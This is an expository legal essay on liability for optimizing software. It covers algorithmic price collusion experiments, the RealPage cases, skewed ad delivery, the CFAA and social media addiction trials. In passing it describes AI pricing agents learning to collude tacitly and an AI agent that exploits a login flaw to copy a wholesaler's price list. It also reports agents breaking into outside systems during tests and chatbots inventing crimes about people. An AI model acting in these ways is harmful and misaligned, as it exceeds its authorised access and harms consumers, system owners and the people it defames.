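The girl in the running example doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hurt her, because neither negligence nor product liability requires it. Other laws depend on what people meant or agreed to do. A company may charge high prices but may not agree on them with its rivals. Some discrimination claims require a discriminatory motive, and the main American hacking statute covers only intentional access. If a company leaves such decisions to software that optimizes an objective, the harm can occur even though nobody intended or agreed to it.

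### High prices without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires at least two parties. Competitors who agree on prices risk prison and triple damages, but a firm that sets a high price on its own does not violate section 1, even if it expects its rivals to do the same.

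Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. At a high price, each earns $1,000 a day. If one cuts its price, it earns $1,500 that day, but then the other follows and both earn $600 a day until prices recover. If that takes two days, the cut gains $500 and loses $800. Both owners can work this out from each other's signs, so they can keep prices high without speaking. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the US Supreme Court has long treated it as lawful. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in federal court who allege only that rivals behaved alike have their cases dismissed at the outset. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner gave a practical reason for not banning tacit collusion. A judge can order competitors to stop meeting, but can hardly order a station owner to ignore a rival's prices.

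Pricing software can arrive at the same result. The classic demonstration is Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who had pairs of simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) was its estimate of all present and future profit from charging price a when the two firms' last prices were s. With 15 possible prices per firm, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated the entry it had just used:

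new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · (highest Q available next period)].

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on the next period's value. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate.

This invented example shows why such a program might stop undercutting. Suppose each firm earns 6 per period while both keep prices high, and the program discounts future profits by a factor of 0.95 per period. Keeping its price high is then worth 6 / (1 − 0.95) = 120. Undercutting earns 9 once, but the rival then cuts its price too, and the program can expect at most 114 from the next period on. Undercutting is therefore worth 9 + 0.95 × 114 = 117.3, so the program keeps its price high.

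Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but their average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and in most cases prices were back up within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits, which suggests that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up.

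The programs learned very slowly, however. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents the prices and profits of the last 100 periods and told each to maximize its user's long-run profit. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, while another repeated the importance of profit. The second version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's, but a lawyer reading both would probably see nothing wrong with either.

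Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so its written plans affect what it does. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

Other experiments suggest that the effect is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that prices were 22% above the competitive level when the agents were alike, but only 10% above it when one was more patient than the other and 7% when they had access to different data. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents kept prices high when they saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every period, even if the firms sold identical goods. They moved towards competitive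 prices when they saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 periods.

The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. In places with two or three competing stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whether anybody made an agreement. If the owners merely bought software and told it to maximize profit, they probably did not violate section 1.

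### RealPage and the new state laws

The biggest American litigation over pricing software concerned something closer to a traditional cartel. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters alleged that competing landlords gave the software confidential data and followed its recommendations, knowing that their rivals were doing the same. On this account, people made the agreement and used the software to carry it out.

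In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the renters' main claims proceed, but under the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts condemn ordinary price-fixing without doing so. The case never reached a verdict. The court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right.

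The US Justice Department and several states brought a separate suit in North Carolina. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement that would stop its software from using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, but would still let it train its models on such data after a year. Landlords have settled too, including a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone that will pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

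These settlements set no precedent for algorithms that reach high prices by themselves. A 2025 federal appeals court ruling on Las Vegas hotel prices is more informative and favours companies. The court held that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely because each licenses the same pricing software.

Some states have changed their own laws. California's amendment (California Legislature, *AB-325 Cartwright Act*, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy, which was mostly illegal already. More importantly, plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, and it is illegal to coerce someone into adopting the algorithm's price. The coercion ban does not require an agreement, according to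 the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Neither change applies to two shops whose agents independently learn not to undercut each other.

New York went further, though only for rents. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) treats a landlord as party to an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents by the recommendations of software that performs a "coordinating function". Such software collects prices or lease data from at least two landlords, processes them and recommends rents. In effect, proof that the software fits this description replaces proof of an agreement. Read literally, the law might cover a landlord whose own AI agent looks up rivals' advertised rents, even if no rival knows about it.

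That breadth has exposed the law to a free-speech challenge. A federal judge in Manhattan granted RealPage a preliminary injunction because the company was "marginally" likely to show that the law restricts protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The injunction covers only part of the law, and New York has asked the judge to reconsider (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

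### Discrimination without a motive

Since 1971, American civil rights law has allowed some discrimination claims without proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that did not need one, because the requirement excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Another theory, disparate treatment, requires proof that the defendant treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait.

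An experiment on Facebook shows why the difference matters for optimization. For "Discrimination through Optimization" (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads with the same target audience. Facebook's system then chose which members of that audience saw each ad, partly by predicting who would respond. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

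To test whether early viewers' clicks caused the skew, the researchers also ran ads with photographs that were too transparent for people to see but that software could still classify. Delivery was skewed in much the same way, which points to Facebook's automated predictions as the cause. The study measured who saw the ads, not who got the jobs, and the researchers had to estimate race from where people lived. But it is strong evidence that neutral targeting can still produce a very unequal audience.

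A disparate treatment claim over such an ad would be difficult, since the advertiser chose a neutral audience and Facebook's engineers wanted people to respond. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff first shows that a particular practice caused the disparity. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve it as well. The last step resembles the search for a reasonable alternative design, and for ad delivery the alternative is again a constraint on the objective.

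Meta accepted such a constraint in 2022, when it settled the Justice Department's housing discrimination suit. It paid $115,054, a trivial sum for Meta but the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and gave up a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it. If half the eligible users are women but only 38% of the viewers are, the gap is 12 points, and the system adjusts delivery to shrink it. Under targets agreed in 2023, Meta had to keep the gap for sex to 10% or less in about 92% of the housing ads covered, and do the same for estimated race in 81%. Few other American settlements have made a company change what its system optimizes.

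The federal government is now unlikely to bring another case like it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and that December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by recipients of federal funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers it.

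Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant blames hiring software for rejections from more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Skewed ad delivery is harder for private plaintiffs to challenge, because people don't know which ads they weren't shown. The skew may go unnoticed unless the government investigates or researchers buy ads to test for it.

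### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue over certain losses, usually of at least $5,000.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to find out what a wholesaler charges for a lamp. The price list is behind a login page, so the agent uses a flaw in the page to get in and copy the list. The shopkeeper expected it to send an email. The developer trained the agent to complete tasks and has never heard of the wholesaler. The agent's steps look deliberate, but it is not a person anyone can prosecute or sue, and neither the shopkeeper nor the developer intended the access. The AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 raise the same difficulty.

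In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers because it copied itself far more often than he had expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not the damage. A person who sends an agent to break into one computer could likewise be guilty if the agent crashes the whole network. The ruling is less helpful in the shopkeeper's case, because the shopkeeper, unlike Morris, didn't intend to enter other people's machines.

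If the shopkeeper reads in the agent's log that it broke in, and then gives it the same task again, they will find it hard to deny intending the access. Deliberately refusing to look at the log may not help either, since courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

As with the chatbot's rare dangerous conversations, the developer may know that a few of its users' millions of tasks will end in a break-in, but not which ones. Tort law often treats people as intending what they know is substantially certain to happen. But the third Restatement's commentary warns against applying this rule to harm that is certain only because an activity is very large. A skyscraper builder who knows that some worker will probably get hurt does not necessarily intend the injury. The developer would be better described as reckless, but the access provision does not cover reckless access. A wholesaler would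 probably do better to sue for negligence.

### Judging people by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer a general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They regard today's AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for others, and argue that the law should judge the people and companies who design, deploy and host them. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also require reasonable care from the people behind the program, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. In their view, where humans already owe more than reasonable care, as trustees do, a company should not be held to a lower standard because it uses software.

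Ayres and Balkin apply the idea to defamation and copyright. An American politician who sues a newspaper for libel must prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a list of crimes doesn't know anything in the sense libel law requires. They would therefore compare it to a badly designed product, and consider whether its makers chose the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and fixed problems as they appeared. Libel law requires proof of knowledge or recklessness because fear of lawsuits might keep people from speaking, but a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

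This approach works well for the wholesaler. A court could consider whether the developer had tested for break-ins, restricted the agent's tools and responded to earlier incidents, without deciding what the agent intended. Discrimination law already includes much of this approach, since disparate-impact liability does not depend on motive.

Presuming intent works badly for pricing, which Ayres and Balkin do not discuss. The law there requires an agreement, and presuming that the software intended high prices does not establish one. A human owner who deliberately keeps prices high while watching the station across the road breaks no law, so software treated like that owner would break none either. To prohibit this kind of pricing, legislators would need a new rule about the software itself. The experiments suggest two starting points. Keppo and colleagues point to limits on data-sharing, and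 Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors should examine how a company deploys an agent as well as its prompt. Limiting data partly answers Turner, because a judge could order a company to remove rivals' prices from its software's inputs. But a shop that cannot see its rivals' prices will also find it harder to undercut them.

Critics can also object that liability will make companies cautious, even if it cannot deter a program. A developer worried about libel suits might train its chatbot to refuse all questions about politicians' crimes, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse deliberate libel of a public figure just because listeners might want to hear it. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the chatbot's refusals would also deprive listeners of accurate answers. A reasonableness standard could take that loss into account, but the developer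 would not know in advance how a jury would weigh it.

The presumption of intent is the weaker half of the proposal. Ayres and Balkin support it with a passage on people who know that a result is certain or substantially certain, yet they would extend it to every reasonable and foreseeable result. A driver can foresee a crash without intending one. If courts applied the presumption to the hacking statute, they could turn a developer's carelessness into a crime. The proposal is much easier to defend if courts use it only to award compensation and still require a guilty mind for punishment.

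*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes judging intent from the agent's behaviour instead of presuming it. The paper lists factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. The price-war experiment gives this approach some support, because changing the agent's written plan changed its prices. But even if a court finds that the agent intended something, it must still decide which human should pay.

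In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through people whom a court can question and replace, but an AI agent may have no identifiable person behind it. Ayres and Balkin's list of designers, users and hosts reduces this problem but doesn't solve it when someone anonymously runs a downloaded model on rented computers. Hit-and-run drivers pose the same problem, and insurance or a public fund usually compensates their victims.

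In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose to start at the design stage, by building agents to obey the laws that bind humans. An agent built that way should have stopped at the wholesaler's login page. It could still keep petrol prices high, because a human owner may lawfully do the same.

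## What have the lawsuits over social media feeds decided?

The American lawsuits over social media feeds have decided less than one might expect from the sums of money involved. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta on consecutive days, and the Los Angeles jury also ruled against YouTube. Most of the big cases that followed ended in settlements, including one that could cost Meta $17.1 billion, and a settlement does not establish that a company broke the law. The Los Angeles verdict also does not resolve the main complaint of the girl in the running example, because the judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for recommending other people's posts.

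### Two groups of cases

American courts often assign similar lawsuits to one judge so that lawyers do not have to repeat the same pre-trial work for each case. Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles handles the California state cases, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland handles the federal cases from across the country. In June, American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reported more than 3,300 state cases and about 2,400 federal ones. Bansal gives a federal total of 3,137 in August. Lawyers advertised more for clients after the March verdicts, which may explain some of the increase.

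The federal group of lawsuits has four kinds of plaintiff. Young people and their parents want compensation for illnesses such as depression. School districts claim that the apps caused a mental health crisis in their schools. Twenty-nine states accuse Meta of breaking consumer-protection and privacy laws. Some Native American tribes have filed a smaller set of cases. A few other states, including New Mexico, sued Meta in their own courts.

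Neither judge can try thousands of cases one by one, so both use bellwether trials, in which a jury hears one case chosen from many similar ones to show how the rest may go. Gonzalez Rogers picked 11 cases, five involving individuals and six involving school districts.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first bellwether plaintiff to get a verdict was a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Fortune (2026). She blamed her compulsive use on infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. She said this use led to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

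The companies tried to end the case before trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to other people's posts. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl replied that a company can be liable for a feature that drives someone to keep watching, even if what she watches is also harmful. K.G.M. had testified that the feature hurt her, and Kuhl let the jury decide whether it had.

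Meta also argued that a warning would have made no difference because K.G.M. had never read Instagram's terms of service. But her lawyers wanted large, prominent warnings. Her mother gave useful evidence for a failure-to-warn claim when she testified that she had learned of the dangers only from a television programme and would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants. Duffy and Delouya reported for CNN that K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, called the apps "digital casinos" in his opening statement in February. He showed jurors Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino. He also described Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. According to Fortune (2026), Lanier said the survey found that children who had experienced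 trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision made little difference.

The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reports that the evidence included a message in which a Meta researcher allegedly wrote "IG is a drug" to a colleague and added, "We're basically pushers". The message is evidence that people inside Meta had noticed a danger, but it is poor evidence of what Instagram does to the brain, because employees exaggerate in chats. Project Myst probably mattered more on foreseeability, because it identified the kind of child at risk.

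The companies blamed K.G.M.'s difficult family life. YouTube's lawyer argued that YouTube is not social media and pointed to her sworn statement that she was not addicted to it. But she had also testified that YouTube contributed to her social media addiction. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), both companies argued that she had kept using the apps because of their content, not the way they scrolled.

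### Seven questions for the jury

Each company had its own list of seven questions. The one for Meta, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), first asks whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five questions concern warnings:

- Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
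- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
- Did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Would a reasonable company have warned them?
- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in the harm?

On 25 March, after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jury answered yes to every question for both companies. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on each question, according to Good Morning America. A civil verdict in California needs only nine.

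The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and added another $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal reports that the punitive damages were split the same way. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, owes $1.8 million. These are very small amounts for companies of their size.

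The jurors did not have to say on the verdict form which features they blamed. Some may have blamed autoplay and others beauty filters, so a company that wanted to make its app safer could not learn from the verdict what to change. General verdicts often have this weakness, but it matters more here because lawyers will use the result to value thousands of other claims.

According to AEI, an American think tank, the judge instructed jurors that a company could not be liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content". They could hold it liable only for harm from features of its own design or operation. So although K.G.M. had blamed algorithmic recommendations, the verdict does not establish that either company ranked posts carelessly. Under the same instructions, a jury could consider whether the girl in the running example watched diet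 videos because the feed never ended, but it could not hold the company liable for putting those videos first.

### The June ruling and the appeals

Both companies asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in a 26-page ruling on 9 June. A judge considering such a request mainly checks whether the evidence was strong enough for a reasonable jury to reach its conclusion, so the ruling does not show that Kuhl would have reached the same verdict herself.

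Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost). She made a similar finding about YouTube. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm that represents K.G.M., quotes her finding that Meta had never adequately warned of the harms its design features posed to minors. She upheld the punitive damages because there was evidence of a "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety.

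Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Meta says the plaintiff's theory is an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judgment is most vulnerable where it separates design from content, because an endless feed has no effect without posts. Kuhl's view that the design need only be a substantial factor in causing the harm is sound tort law, but it does not settle how far Congress meant to protect the companies.

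### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children. On 24 March, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties, according to Hollingsworth's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026). At $5,000 per violation, that is 75,000 violations. The penalty is more than 60 times the K.G.M. award, mainly because the state could count violations across the public, while K.G.M. sued only for herself.

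The state also alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended the accounts of would-be abusers to children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes documents from the March trials showing that people could report an account 16 times for predatory behaviour before Meta banned it. It argues that a company with such a rule is choosing to tolerate a known risk, which is much harder to defend than failing to catch every dangerous post.

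A second phase, tried by a judge without a jury, began in May. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. It asked the judge to order effective age checks, the removal of predators and an end to encrypted messages for minors. The court ordered Meta to set up a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people, which brought the total to $942 million.

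The jury's verdict gives injured users only limited encouragement, because it depended on whether Meta had deceived consumers. A company could in principle avoid the same verdict by describing its dangerous feed honestly.

### The schools and the states

The first federal bellwether trial was due to begin in June, in a suit by the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. All four companies settled in May for a total of $27 million, including $9 million from Meta, so no jury decided whether they must pay for the effects of students' compulsive use of their platforms on the district's schools. Other districts can use the amount as a starting point for negotiations, but it does not show what a jury would have awarded.

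The states' case against Meta did go to trial. Gonzalez Rogers had mostly refused both sides' requests to decide it without one, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, on 18 August, with claims under their consumer-protection laws. The trial also covered all 29 states' claims that Meta had illegally collected children's data. Meta said it could face damages of up to $1.4 trillion, close to its market value.

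Eight days later Meta settled, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal covers claims by 47 states. The District of Columbia and several US territories also joined. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas reached a separate agreement, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) estimates that the two agreements together could cost Meta about $18 billion.

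Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that only $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on comparable payments and restrictions, in which case it would also lengthen its night-time block on teenagers and tighten their daily time limit. This suits both sides, because the states get another reason to pursue Meta's rivals, and Meta avoids the strictest limits while teenagers can still move to a less restricted app. The states can spend the money on things like after-school programmes and youth mental health, but injured users get no compensation from the deal and have to pursue their own claims.

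Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps and restrict their access and notifications at night. It will hide the number of likes by default, remove certain filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, prompt teenagers to take breaks and give parents more controls. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that doesn't use their personal data. Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy.

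These changes mostly limit how long teenagers use the apps and don't change the ranking's objective. If the girl in the running example used an app with the same rules, she would still get the engagement-ranked feed unless she changed a setting, and the diet video would still come first. Infinite scroll also stays, although it was central to the K.G.M. trial. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, objects that the deal relies too much on parents and too little on changing the default algorithms. Project Myst supports that criticism, if Lanier described its results correctly.

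An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report problems directly to a committee of states. Meta must produce a plan to fix any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. That is a pity, because outside researchers could use data on teenagers from before and after the changes to study whether limits on use improve health.

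Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta conceded that governments can regulate platform design. Her argument goes too far, because a company can agree to restrictions that a court or legislature could not impose on it. Some critics of the deal worry that the states obtained concessions that would have been unconstitutional as a law or court order (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

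### The second Los Angeles trial

Kuhl had planned the second Los Angeles bellwether trial for July, but it never took place because the plaintiff settled with the other three companies and then withdrew the claims against Meta. The next two plaintiffs were Kadence and Shawna, teenagers from Mississippi and Illinois. A Meta lawyer called their cases "fundamentally different", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*, but a single jury was due to hear both.

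This trial would have been the closest yet to the girl's case, because the teenagers blamed the apps for eating disorders as well as depression and anxiety (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). TikTok and YouTube settled weeks beforehand. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap followed on 2 November, the week opening statements were due. The terms are confidential.

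Experts disagree about why the companies settled. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the child-safety campaigner Sarah Gardner argues that Snap feared the release of its internal documents. The law professor Gregory Dickinson thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but do not trust juries to accept them. Both explanations are plausible, and a company might also settle for a modest sum to avoid an expensive trial. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most without knowing the settlement amounts.

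### What must other courts follow?

Settlements and jury verdicts bind only the parties involved, so other courts do not have to follow them. Kuhl's rulings matter in practice because she oversees thousands of similar cases, but a California trial judge's decisions are not binding precedent either. A published decision on the K.G.M. appeals would bind trial judges throughout the state, which makes the appeals legally more important than the $17.1 billion deal. New York's lower courts do have to follow the Buffalo ruling, but that case concerned a user's crime against other people.

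The bellwether trials have not provided much statistical evidence either. Law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that they are meant to show how often plaintiffs are likely to win and what each case is worth. By early November the Los Angeles proceeding had produced one verdict, for the plaintiff. Even if plaintiffs won only one jury trial in ten, they would have had a 10% chance of winning the first.

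The possible values are just as far apart. If all 3,300 state cases were worth $6 million each, the total would be $19.8 billion. If half the plaintiffs won an average of $1 million and the rest got nothing, it would be $1.65 billion. More verdicts would narrow this range only if the cases that reach juries are typical. If companies settle the cases they most expect to lose, the remaining trials will make the claims as a whole look weaker than they are. Plaintiffs dropping weak cases would have the opposite effect.

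In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, Goldman warns that companies may redesign their services in ways that hurt communities who benefit from social media and had no voice in the K.G.M. case. A gay teenager in a small town, for instance, might lose contact with the only other gay people he knows. Negligence law is supposed to consider such benefits, but a jury that has spent weeks hearing about one woman's illness may well give them too little weight.

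### Proxy or deliberate design?

Many of the plaintiffs' supporters do not think the harm was an accident of optimization. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that the companies engineered their products to be addictive and kept the designs to boost use, even though they knew users were getting hurt.

The question about danger put to the K.G.M. jury covered both what Meta knew and what it should have known, so the jury could answer yes without deciding whether Meta had ignored a warning or never looked for the danger. The jury also found "malice, oppression, or fraud." Under California law, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, and Kuhl upheld the punitive damages on that kind of evidence. A juror could therefore have voted for punitive damages while believing that nobody at Meta wanted K.G.M. to become depressed. Her case fits best with harm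 that a company knows about and tolerates.

Infinite scroll and autoplay also differ from the diet video in the running example. Engineers designed both features on purpose, whereas the ranking model learned from data that the girl would watch the video. A proxy could still explain why a company keeps such features. If a product team tests every new feature and releases those that raise engagement, features that make people use the app compulsively will tend to pass, even if nobody on the team wants compulsive users. The team is then optimizing a proxy by hand, much as the ranking model does automatically. Kuhl's June ruling fits this explanation, since she found evidence that YouTube's features "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction".

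This explanation is a weak excuse, because compulsive use is an obvious way to get high engagement. A company that rewards its teams for increasing watch time should expect that some children will be unable to stop watching. It can more plausibly say it did not intend the depression or body dysmorphia that may follow, but after a study like Project Myst it could not easily call them unforeseeable.

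New Mexico's allegation about abusers' accounts is closer to a pure proxy failure. A system that suggests accounts by predicting who will interact with whom could introduce predatory adults to children without anyone planning it. But the state won $375 million by proving deception, so the jury did not have to decide whether the system was badly designed. In Los Angeles, the jury could not decide a similar question about the ranking of posts because of the instruction on recommendations. Whether a later jury may decide that question depends mainly on Section 230 and the First Amendment.

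## Does Section 230 or the First Amendment protect algorithmic recommendations?

The company in the running example has a defence that a carmaker lacks, because somebody else made the diet video and a US law, Section 230, largely shields online services from liability for what other people post. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the matter treat recommending a post as part of publishing it, so that Section 230 protects the recommendation too. One appeals court disagrees, and the Supreme Court has not settled the conflict. The company could also argue that its ranking is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. A federal judge in California rejected that argument from Meta, Google and TikTok in August 2026, and the companies have appealed.

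### Three conditions

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's libel because it screened posts much as a newspaper editor does. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Congress wanted services to remove offensive material without running this risk, so it passed Section 230 the next year. Subsection (c)(1) forbids treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider".

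Courts commonly use a test from a 2009 case against Yahoo. A company has to meet all three conditions:

- It provides or uses an interactive computer service, as every social media company does.
- The plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.
- Somebody else provided the information that the claim concerns.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, looks at what the company would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to monitor other people's posts, Section 230 bars the claim, even if the plaintiff describes the claim as one for defective design.

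A company also loses the protection for material it helped to create. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, because the site had helped to develop the answers. A site keeps the protection for what users write in an empty text box, because they can type what they like.

### Recommending as publishing

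In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families alleged that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas posts to people likely to welcome them. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to place material and which readers to aim it at, and that Facebook was doing the same with an algorithm.

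Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who reads everything two authors have written, tells one of them that they would get along, and keeps calling with more names. Katzmann thought this acquaintance would be a matchmaker, not the publisher of the authors' work, and that Facebook's suggestions of friends and groups likewise carried Facebook's own message.

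The Fourth Circuit sided with the *Force* majority in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit by the child of a victim of the Charleston church shooting. The court compared ranking posts to an editor's choice of what goes on the front page. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

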